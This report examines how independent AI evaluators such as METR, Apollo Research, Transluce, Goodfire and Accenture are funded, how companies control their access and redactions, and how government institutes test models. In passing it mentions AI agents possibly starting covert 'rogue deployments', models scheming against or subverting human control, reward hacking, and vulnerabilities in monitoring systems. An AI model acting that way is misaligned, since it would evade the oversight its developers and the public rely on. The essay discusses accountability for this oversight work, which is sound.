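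| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, known as "scheming" | Fees from the companies it evaluates; it also has a monitoring product |
| Goodfire, a startup | What happens inside a model as it works | Investors, including Anthropic |
| Accenture, a consultancy | Anthropic's models and safeguards | Anthropic pays for the evaluations, and Accenture also helps businesses use Anthropic's models |

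### METR's donors and free tokens

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts, and its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also funds it. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

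METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. METR was previously open to gifts from individual employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

The ban mentions employees but not investors. One of METR's supporters, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommends grants that come largely from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. There is no evidence that this has affected METR's work on Anthropic. Tallinn has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, so it isn't obvious what findings a donor like him would want. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose any remaining ones in the relevant report.

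AI companies give METR free tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Companies normally charge customers per token. METR calls its free supply "significant" and uses it for evaluations, research and engineering.

METR has to run a model to test it, so free tokens for an evaluation resemble a company opening its files to an auditor. Free tokens for METR's own research and engineering are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do without. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that it takes no money from AI companies while those companies cover some of its running costs.

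METR's funding page does not give a value for the free tokens. Suppose they would cost $5 million a year at normal prices (an invented figure). An organisation that had just raised $71 million could pay that, even if the donations had to last several years. For models that anyone can buy access to, the free tokens therefore probably create only a modest dependence.

AI companies give METR free tokens, as well as access to unreleased models and internal records that it can't buy at any price. A company that wanted to punish METR would do far more damage by withdrawing that access than by charging for the tokens.

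METR has published adverse findings despite that dependence. In May 2026, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR also published accounts of new vulnerabilities in the systems used to monitor AI agents within Anthropic, in March, and within OpenAI, in October.

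Neither company cut METR off after it criticised them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside assessors. But by then both companies had publicly promised more outside scrutiny, and dropping a well-known critic would have been embarrassing. A list of vulnerabilities is also useful to a company, because it can fix them. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is the better test of whether criticism endangers access, because it challenged a conclusion that Anthropic had published.

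### Fees at OpenAI

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Payment can be money, free or subsidised use of its models, or both, and some assessors decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results, but an assessor may still hope for the next contract, as with the flat fee at an ethics board. OpenAI does not say how much it pays.

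The contract excerpts published with this account help explain why fees are hard to find. They call the assessor a "Supplier" and list the agreement's terms as OpenAI's confidential information, so an assessor that signed such a clause could not reveal its fee without permission. Two assessors announced their terms in November 2026, so OpenAI does sometimes allow assessors to discuss them.

Apollo Research charges for its evaluations on principle. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that Apollo should generally ask for the market rate until better mechanisms exist. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

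There is some case for charging fees, since some of Gujarat's underpaid auditors evidently made up readings. An evaluator that refuses fees needs donors who will pay for equally thorough work. The risk for Apollo is depending on one client. To judge that risk, readers would need to know what share of its income each AI company provides, which Apollo's published policy does not require it to disclose.

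Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. The published policy covers grants and investments but does not mention product sales. If a company that Apollo evaluates bought Watcher, Apollo would have more to lose from offending that company, as accountants did when they sold consulting to the companies they audited. Apollo could also gain from alarming findings, because they make monitoring look more necessary. These are inferences from Apollo's incentives, and nobody has shown either effect in its results.

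Six Apollo Research staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. Apollo and OpenAI had already worked together to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming. Apollo's staff therefore know where to look for problems, but they may have to judge methods they have published on with OpenAI's researchers.

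Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment for a six-week assessment due to start in early December 2026. OpenAI will provide computing, devices and a temporary workspace. It must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce could still lose future access to OpenAI. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. That access could be very valuable to a research organisation even without a fee.

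### The reported offer for Goodfire

Goodfire has the most complicated ties of OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is one of its investors. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI had explored buying the startup for more than $5 billion. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz calls all four assessors good choices but writes that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

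OpenAI's description of the role supports him. Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This work is useful, but outsiders can rely on it less than on a report written for the public.

The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value its independence, or at least that they expect to do better without OpenAI, but it does not rule out a later sale. If a harsh report lowered the chance of a $5 billion sale by one percentage point, the owners' expected loss would be less than $50 million, because they would still own the company or could sell it to someone else. The prospect of a sale could still easily matter more to them than any fee for the assessment. Anthropic's stake might create the opposite bias, since an investor in Goodfire could gain from bad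 news about OpenAI.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models. Faculty, an AI business Accenture owns, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

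The $1 billion is a forecast of investment, not a disclosed fee, and the announcement does not separate payments to Accenture from other spending. If Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture, that would be at least $200 million a year. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly but would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, neither of which is available yet.

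Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Stanciuc reports that Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Accenture advises businesses on adopting AI and has built a practice around Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe could worry its own customers. This gives Accenture a reason to want good results, separate from its fee. Faculty's evaluators will need an internal wall like the one between research and banking at investment banks to be independent of Accenture's consultants, and someone outside Accenture will need to enforce it.

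Accenture's size counts in favour of its independence. Even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of around $70 billion. Linda DeAngelo's argument about auditors suggests that Accenture has far more to lose from a scandal than from a quarrel with one client. But the partners who run the Claude practice might weigh those risks differently, because their careers depend on it.

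In October Anthropic said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture can plausibly meet this standard, because it could survive without Anthropic. Accenture would find it harder to meet a standard that also ruled out large commercial ties.

Anthropic now works with a paid evaluator, Accenture, and an unpaid one, METR. It also works with SecureBio, which tests what models know about dangerous biology. If METR and Accenture examined the same models and Accenture's findings were consistently milder, that would be some evidence of bias, although the two also differ in expertise.

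### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

An earlier dispute showed how secrecy about funding can damage trust in a result even if nobody cheated. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of original, very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

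Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said its contract barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

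After a public complaint in January 2025, Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. Epoch promised to be open about funding and data access in future, and said it would set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. A model that had learned the other answers would probably do worse on those 50 than on the rest, so this safeguard could detect cheating as well as discourage it.

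In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, much lower than the score from OpenAI's own test in December. The gap does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the two tests used different models and different sets of problems, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power. Epoch was nevertheless willing to publish a figure well below its funder's. The late disclosure and OpenAI's access to the answers are documented, but any effect on o3's score is only suspected.

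### Staff, friendships and shared beliefs

Evaluation organisations recruit from the same small group of researchers as the companies they test. On its *Careers* page, METR offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, which makes it easier for staff to stay. But AI companies can also offer shares, which a nonprofit cannot, so some evaluation staff may still hope for a job at an AI company.

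People also move from AI companies to evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee left to work at METR in 2026. A former employee knows how the company works and where it might hide or overlook a problem, but may also have friends there, and possibly shares. Apollo's rule would keep a shareholder out of an evaluation of that company. OpenAI's protocols for its new assessors include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", though a waiting period does little about friendships.

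The case that attracted the most attention was METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. METR has said it takes no funding from the leading AI companies.

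The spokesperson's reply shows that Christiano was not on the board during the investigation, but it does not remove the appearance of closeness. Conflict-of-interest rules often cover family ties and future positions because they can create that appearance. But Curi's article reports no finding that the relationship changed.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging what models can do. This is a reasonable defence of hiring them, but a less convincing answer to the risk of moral seduction.

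Some critics, including White House officials and AI executives, think existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies. METR staff have also faced criticism for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members consider AI a threat to humanity's survival. Evaluators who are too friendly with AI companies would understate the danger, while those who fear AI might overstate it.

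Kalkar and colleagues make a more specific version of the second complaint. They warn of "ideological capture" and argue that plans for independent evaluation focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglect everyday harms, such as those from software that screens job applicants. They work at evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in how the field divides its attention, but the narrow focus they describe is easy to confirm. METR says its mission is to find evidence about AI risks so that the world can avoid "catastrophic mistakes", and it names loss of human control as its main concern.

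A shared outlook can influence which questions evaluators ask without biasing their answers. METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a finding that does not suit a belief in rapid AI progress. One such result can't rule out a slant elsewhere, but it suggests that METR does not report only evidence of AI's growing power.

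Choosing evaluators from outside this community would bring other conflicts. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has a reason to keep them happy and win repeat business. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies could review each other's models. Competitors would have little reason to be lenient, but they would have a reason to exaggerate faults. Companies would also hesitate to show their unreleased models to a rival.

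## What AI companies let outside evaluators see and publish

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company still needs the company's permission to see its unreleased models and internal records and to publish what they show. When METR began, it had little access and little freedom to publish. It did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. METR has since said that this work was not an audit and that it lacked the access for a proper evaluation.

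By 2026 METR could see and publish far more, but its rights still varied by contract. In May it released a report on four companies, none of which had a right to approve it, but it released its October review of Anthropic's work under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole document.

### Four companies with the option to leave silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

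METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make those deployments highly robust against efforts to stop them. METR sent the companies a draft as a notice a week before publication and made only minor edits, to fix errors or add information. Some of its earlier contracts had required it to submit reports for approval.

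A company could leave the pilot silently and for any reason until it had approved any of its non-public information for the report. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether any others started and left. METR could have reduced this problem by publishing the number of companies that dropped out, without naming them. The right to leave also gives evaluators a reason to write a milder private draft, because a harsh one might drive a company away.

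The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note to the reader.

METR was unusually frank about how its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. For example, it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

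Any careful evaluator would drop a claim that is both weak and irrelevant, but it is harder to know whether METR would have dropped an equally weak claim that made a company look good. If METR held criticism to a stricter standard than praise, the report could favour the companies even though every sentence in it was accurate. Avoiding comparisons between companies also leaves out information that a regulator would want when deciding which company to inspect first.

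METR stands by its conclusions and mentions no threat from any company. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, so it would need the same companies again. This is ordinary access dependence, and METR deserves credit for describing it, since few evaluators in the earlier cases did.

That same month, METR found a good way to keep a company's corrections from obscuring METR's criticism. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which describe the dangers it sees in its models and why it thinks they are manageable. When METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, it objected that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, including its own tests.

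METR expected Anthropic to revise its report, so METR published two reviews, one of the text it had received and one of the expected revision. It recommended the first review to readers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

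### The pledges of September and October 2026

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model that works against its developer could do so inside the company long before the public can use it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which can't be examined by testing the model alone. Apollo's example is the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose origins lay too early in development for a final test to reach. Apollo would gain work if outside testing started earlier, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on its motives.

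The proposed remedy is embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by pledging that OpenAI would also take in evaluators with employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much looser than Altman's, because a company could partner with an evaluator and still show it very little.

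METR published its own principles on 14 October. Under them, it seeks the right to tell readers whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A company can still remove evidence under these principles, but not secretly. Readers received no such warning under the secrecy clause in Betty Dong's contract.

The next day Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

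Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the power to require that certain sensitive findings be redacted. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

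Five days later METR published a review it had agreed to under the old terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Still, METR needed a company's permission to publish in October, which it had not needed in May.

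### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's first high-access assessment at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. AI that helps build better AI could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

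The visit amounted to about 28 person-weeks of work, which is much more than reading a report takes but not much for examining a whole company's research. It started before the September pledge, and Anthropic announced employee-like access only two weeks before the visit ended, so the team may not have had that access throughout.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

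| Measurement | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

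METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

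The public can see the benchmark analysis and how much the answer changes under other assumptions, but not what METR considered its best evidence. The subtitle of Brinsa's (2026) commentary, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, therefore goes a little too far in complaining that the public "got the verdict without the evidence". According to METR, much of its best evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Brinsa also reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project thought a doubling likely. A summary by one group of experts is a poor substitute for evidence that experts can reasonably disagree about.

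Readers can roughly check for selective redaction by comparing the published evidence with METR's conclusion, which draws on everything METR saw. If Anthropic had removed mainly the signs of rapid progress, the published evidence would suggest slower progress than METR concluded. The two nearly match, with a published index of 1.9 and an overall estimate of about 2. This is only mildly reassuring, because METR probably gave the index a lot of weight in its estimate.

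### An early-warning threshold

On the same day, METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. This was an adverse finding, because such a threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

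METR had read a private version of the risk report, in which Anthropic was less confident than in the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

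Anthropic could have kept this difference secret, since outsiders would not have known of it without METR's access. Its disclosure is the best evidence that the arrangement allowed real criticism. The estimate of a doubling is weaker evidence, because it did not clearly hurt Anthropic and it supported an argument the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made. In September he had named acceleration as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down.

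Most of the public will have seen only the headline number. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

### Parliament's request for the missing evidence

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted safety report. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction.

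Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026) wrote that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the omitted material because the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White gave this one reason for all the redactions and did not address them individually. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White also accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

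Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that a parliamentary committee could still see it in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is a good one because Anthropic says it is worried about rival developers learning something, and the committee does not develop AI. A confidential copy could still leak, and the committee's members may lack the expertise to judge the evidence. Anthropic could reduce both problems by letting the members and a technical adviser read the report in a secure room without taking a copy away.

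Anthropic's reason has some merit on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing details that would speed up competitors could make the danger worse. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't separate the two motives without seeing what the company removed.

### The case for publishing evidence

Six weeks before METR's report, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an evaluator's verdict is not enough, because the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for evaluators to act mainly as auditors. She argues that most of companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks outside investigators can do more good by producing concrete evidence and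 publishing as much of it as possible.

She expects companies to learn from each other's evidence. Rivals find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Published evidence would also let outside scientists join the debate. These scientists stand to be harmed if AI escapes control, but they gain much less than company employees from moving faster.

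Cotra's third reason is that publishing the evidence and methods makes it harder for an AI company to get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator. If an evaluator publishes only a general judgment about risk, nobody else can easily tell whether the investigation was any good. She accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or the code.

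By that standard, the November report gives readers too little information to judge METR's work. They can assess how METR handled the benchmark data, but a weaker evaluator could have reached the same overall verdict from the hidden evidence without outsiders knowing.

Cotra's argument about companies learning from each other also conflicts with Anthropic's reason for the redactions. A public document that helps a rival monitor its models might also help it train them faster. An evaluator examining a monitoring system can often separate the two kinds of information. This is much harder in a study of research speed, where the most informative evidence may be whatever makes the research fast.

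### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will search for failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will work on site to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model exploits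 its scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's assessment has the most detailed published terms. Its team will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that models do not attempt to do so in tough tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess.

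According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo Research's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls its rights to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the pilot.

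| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six people for four months |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may tell readers | Whether the company made redactions and whether findings depended on them | How the redactions affect the conclusions |
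| Public reports | Published on 5 November | Two planned |

Apollo's terms limit redaction more tightly on paper, but the limit may be hard to enforce because it depends on OpenAI's motive. Almost any embarrassing fact about an unreleased model will also be confidential, so OpenAI could usually give a permitted reason for removing it. OpenAI's protocols provide for dispute resolution, which would matter most in such a case.

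Under a separate rule, Apollo could publish what OpenAI employees told it only if OpenAI formally attested that it was true or Apollo established it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo might confirm this from a log. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer said.

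Such a rule is sensible because employees can be wrong or speak loosely, and a formal attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But the rule also means that OpenAI's managers may learn what an employee told Apollo, and on a small team they could probably guess who said it. An engineer who knows this may decide to say nothing. The rule would work better if Apollo could also get documents that settle such questions without first asking for an attestation.

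### How far OpenAI's pilot falls short

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet the pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise, and he interprets this as a retreat. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

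Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomes the pilot. He considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of it. He hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step toward fuller access.

Starting small is defensible, because an outsider with an employee's access could accidentally leak a model or a trade secret, and each side has to learn how to work with the other. But the narrow scope is still a serious limitation, because employees sometimes find problems nobody asked them to look for. METR can search OpenAI's largest training run thoroughly and miss a failure in another. OpenAI could have met more of Altman's pledge by letting assessors follow leads outside the agreed scope, even if they had to ask first.

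### Which terms have survived a test

In November, Anthropic redacted a great deal, and METR exercised its right to disclose redactions by telling readers so in its opening paragraph. The companies also kept to the rule that they had no right to approve the May report, although a company that objected strongly enough could have withdrawn before the end.

The November report does not show whether METR can publish a conclusion that Anthropic wants to suppress. Anthropic's right covered any non-public information, which might include an estimate calculated from internal data. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic broadly agreed with them. Anthropic's unused veto over the October review is just as uninformative, since a company has no reason to block a review it finds acceptable. Apollo's limit on redactions and its rule on attestation will first be tested when Apollo finishes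 a report.

Until someone else sees the full November report, readers have to trust that METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly and did not soften its judgment to keep its access. METR says that its relationships with companies affected how readily it contested redactions in the spring, though it stands by its conclusions. Byrne's committee could help check METR's interpretation by reading the full report confidentially, particularly if an independent specialist took part.

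Neither the committee nor METR can easily check whether Anthropic showed METR everything that mattered. Wagner called Meta's election study "independence by permission", and the phrase also applies here. Employee-like access helps if it lets evaluators search internal systems themselves instead of requesting each document by name.

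## Government AI institutes that test models by agreement

Britain and the United States each fund a public body to test AI models, so a company that dislikes a finding can't cut either body's budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is part of the government's science and technology department. It reports funding of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department.

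With public money, the company can no longer decide whether to renew the evaluator's funding, but it still decides whether an institute sees a model before release and on what terms, and it can offer the institute's staff better-paid jobs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) treats an evaluator as controlling its resources only if no provider can withdraw them at will. By that standard, AISI controls its money but not its supply of unreleased models. In the earlier arithmetic, V is now the chance to test the next model instead of a fee.

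An institute that loses early access can still test a model once it is on sale. But its findings then come too late for problems to be fixed before release, and some of the most capable models never go on general sale.

### What is public about the agreements

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A separate White House framework, described below, also covers government access to models before release.

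| | UK institute | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release, if the company agrees | CAISI tests before and after release; the White House framework provides for access up to 30 days before |
| Confidentiality | Ministers do not list the models the institute has received | The framework is unpublished, and its cyber benchmarks are classified |
| Publication | Where commercial and security concerns allow | CAISI has published some evaluations |
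| Right to withdraw | Access is voluntary | Voluntary on paper, though some people familiar with the process dispute this |

The British policy makes it hard to count how often companies refuse access. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google's Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on such access, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the institute publishes no result for a model, outsiders can't tell whether the company refused access or the institute tested the model and kept the result private.

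The institute's first trends report drew on tests of more than 30 models but gave aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Aggregated results can show how fast AI is improving but are of little use to readers who want to know which company's safeguards are weakest.

Both institutes also help companies improve their products. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with both institutes to strengthen safeguards. Such work can give testers unusually deep access, but it also means they may later have to judge safeguards they helped design.

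### The framework the White House kept private

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the order gives the US government a voluntary preview before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models it covers. Officials then wrote a framework to implement the order. On 4 August they briefed a few companies on the framework and said they would not publish it.

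Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the White House's framework is expected to set terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the administration's pre-release review applies only to "closed" models, which their developers keep under tight control.

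The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. Some secrecy could be justified. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to pass them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities American officials fear most. Companies might also share more if they knew their trade secrets would stay private.

In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right called for publication of the White House AI framework. Their letter argued that secrecy would reduce public trust and could entrench the biggest developers, because makers of open models did not know the rules (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little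 about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plan a "de facto licensing regime".

The critics have the better argument about procedure. The government could keep its test questions and thresholds classified and still publish who conducts a review, how long it lasts, whether a company may withdraw and who decides what becomes public. Unless it publishes those terms, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers are independent of the companies or of the White House.

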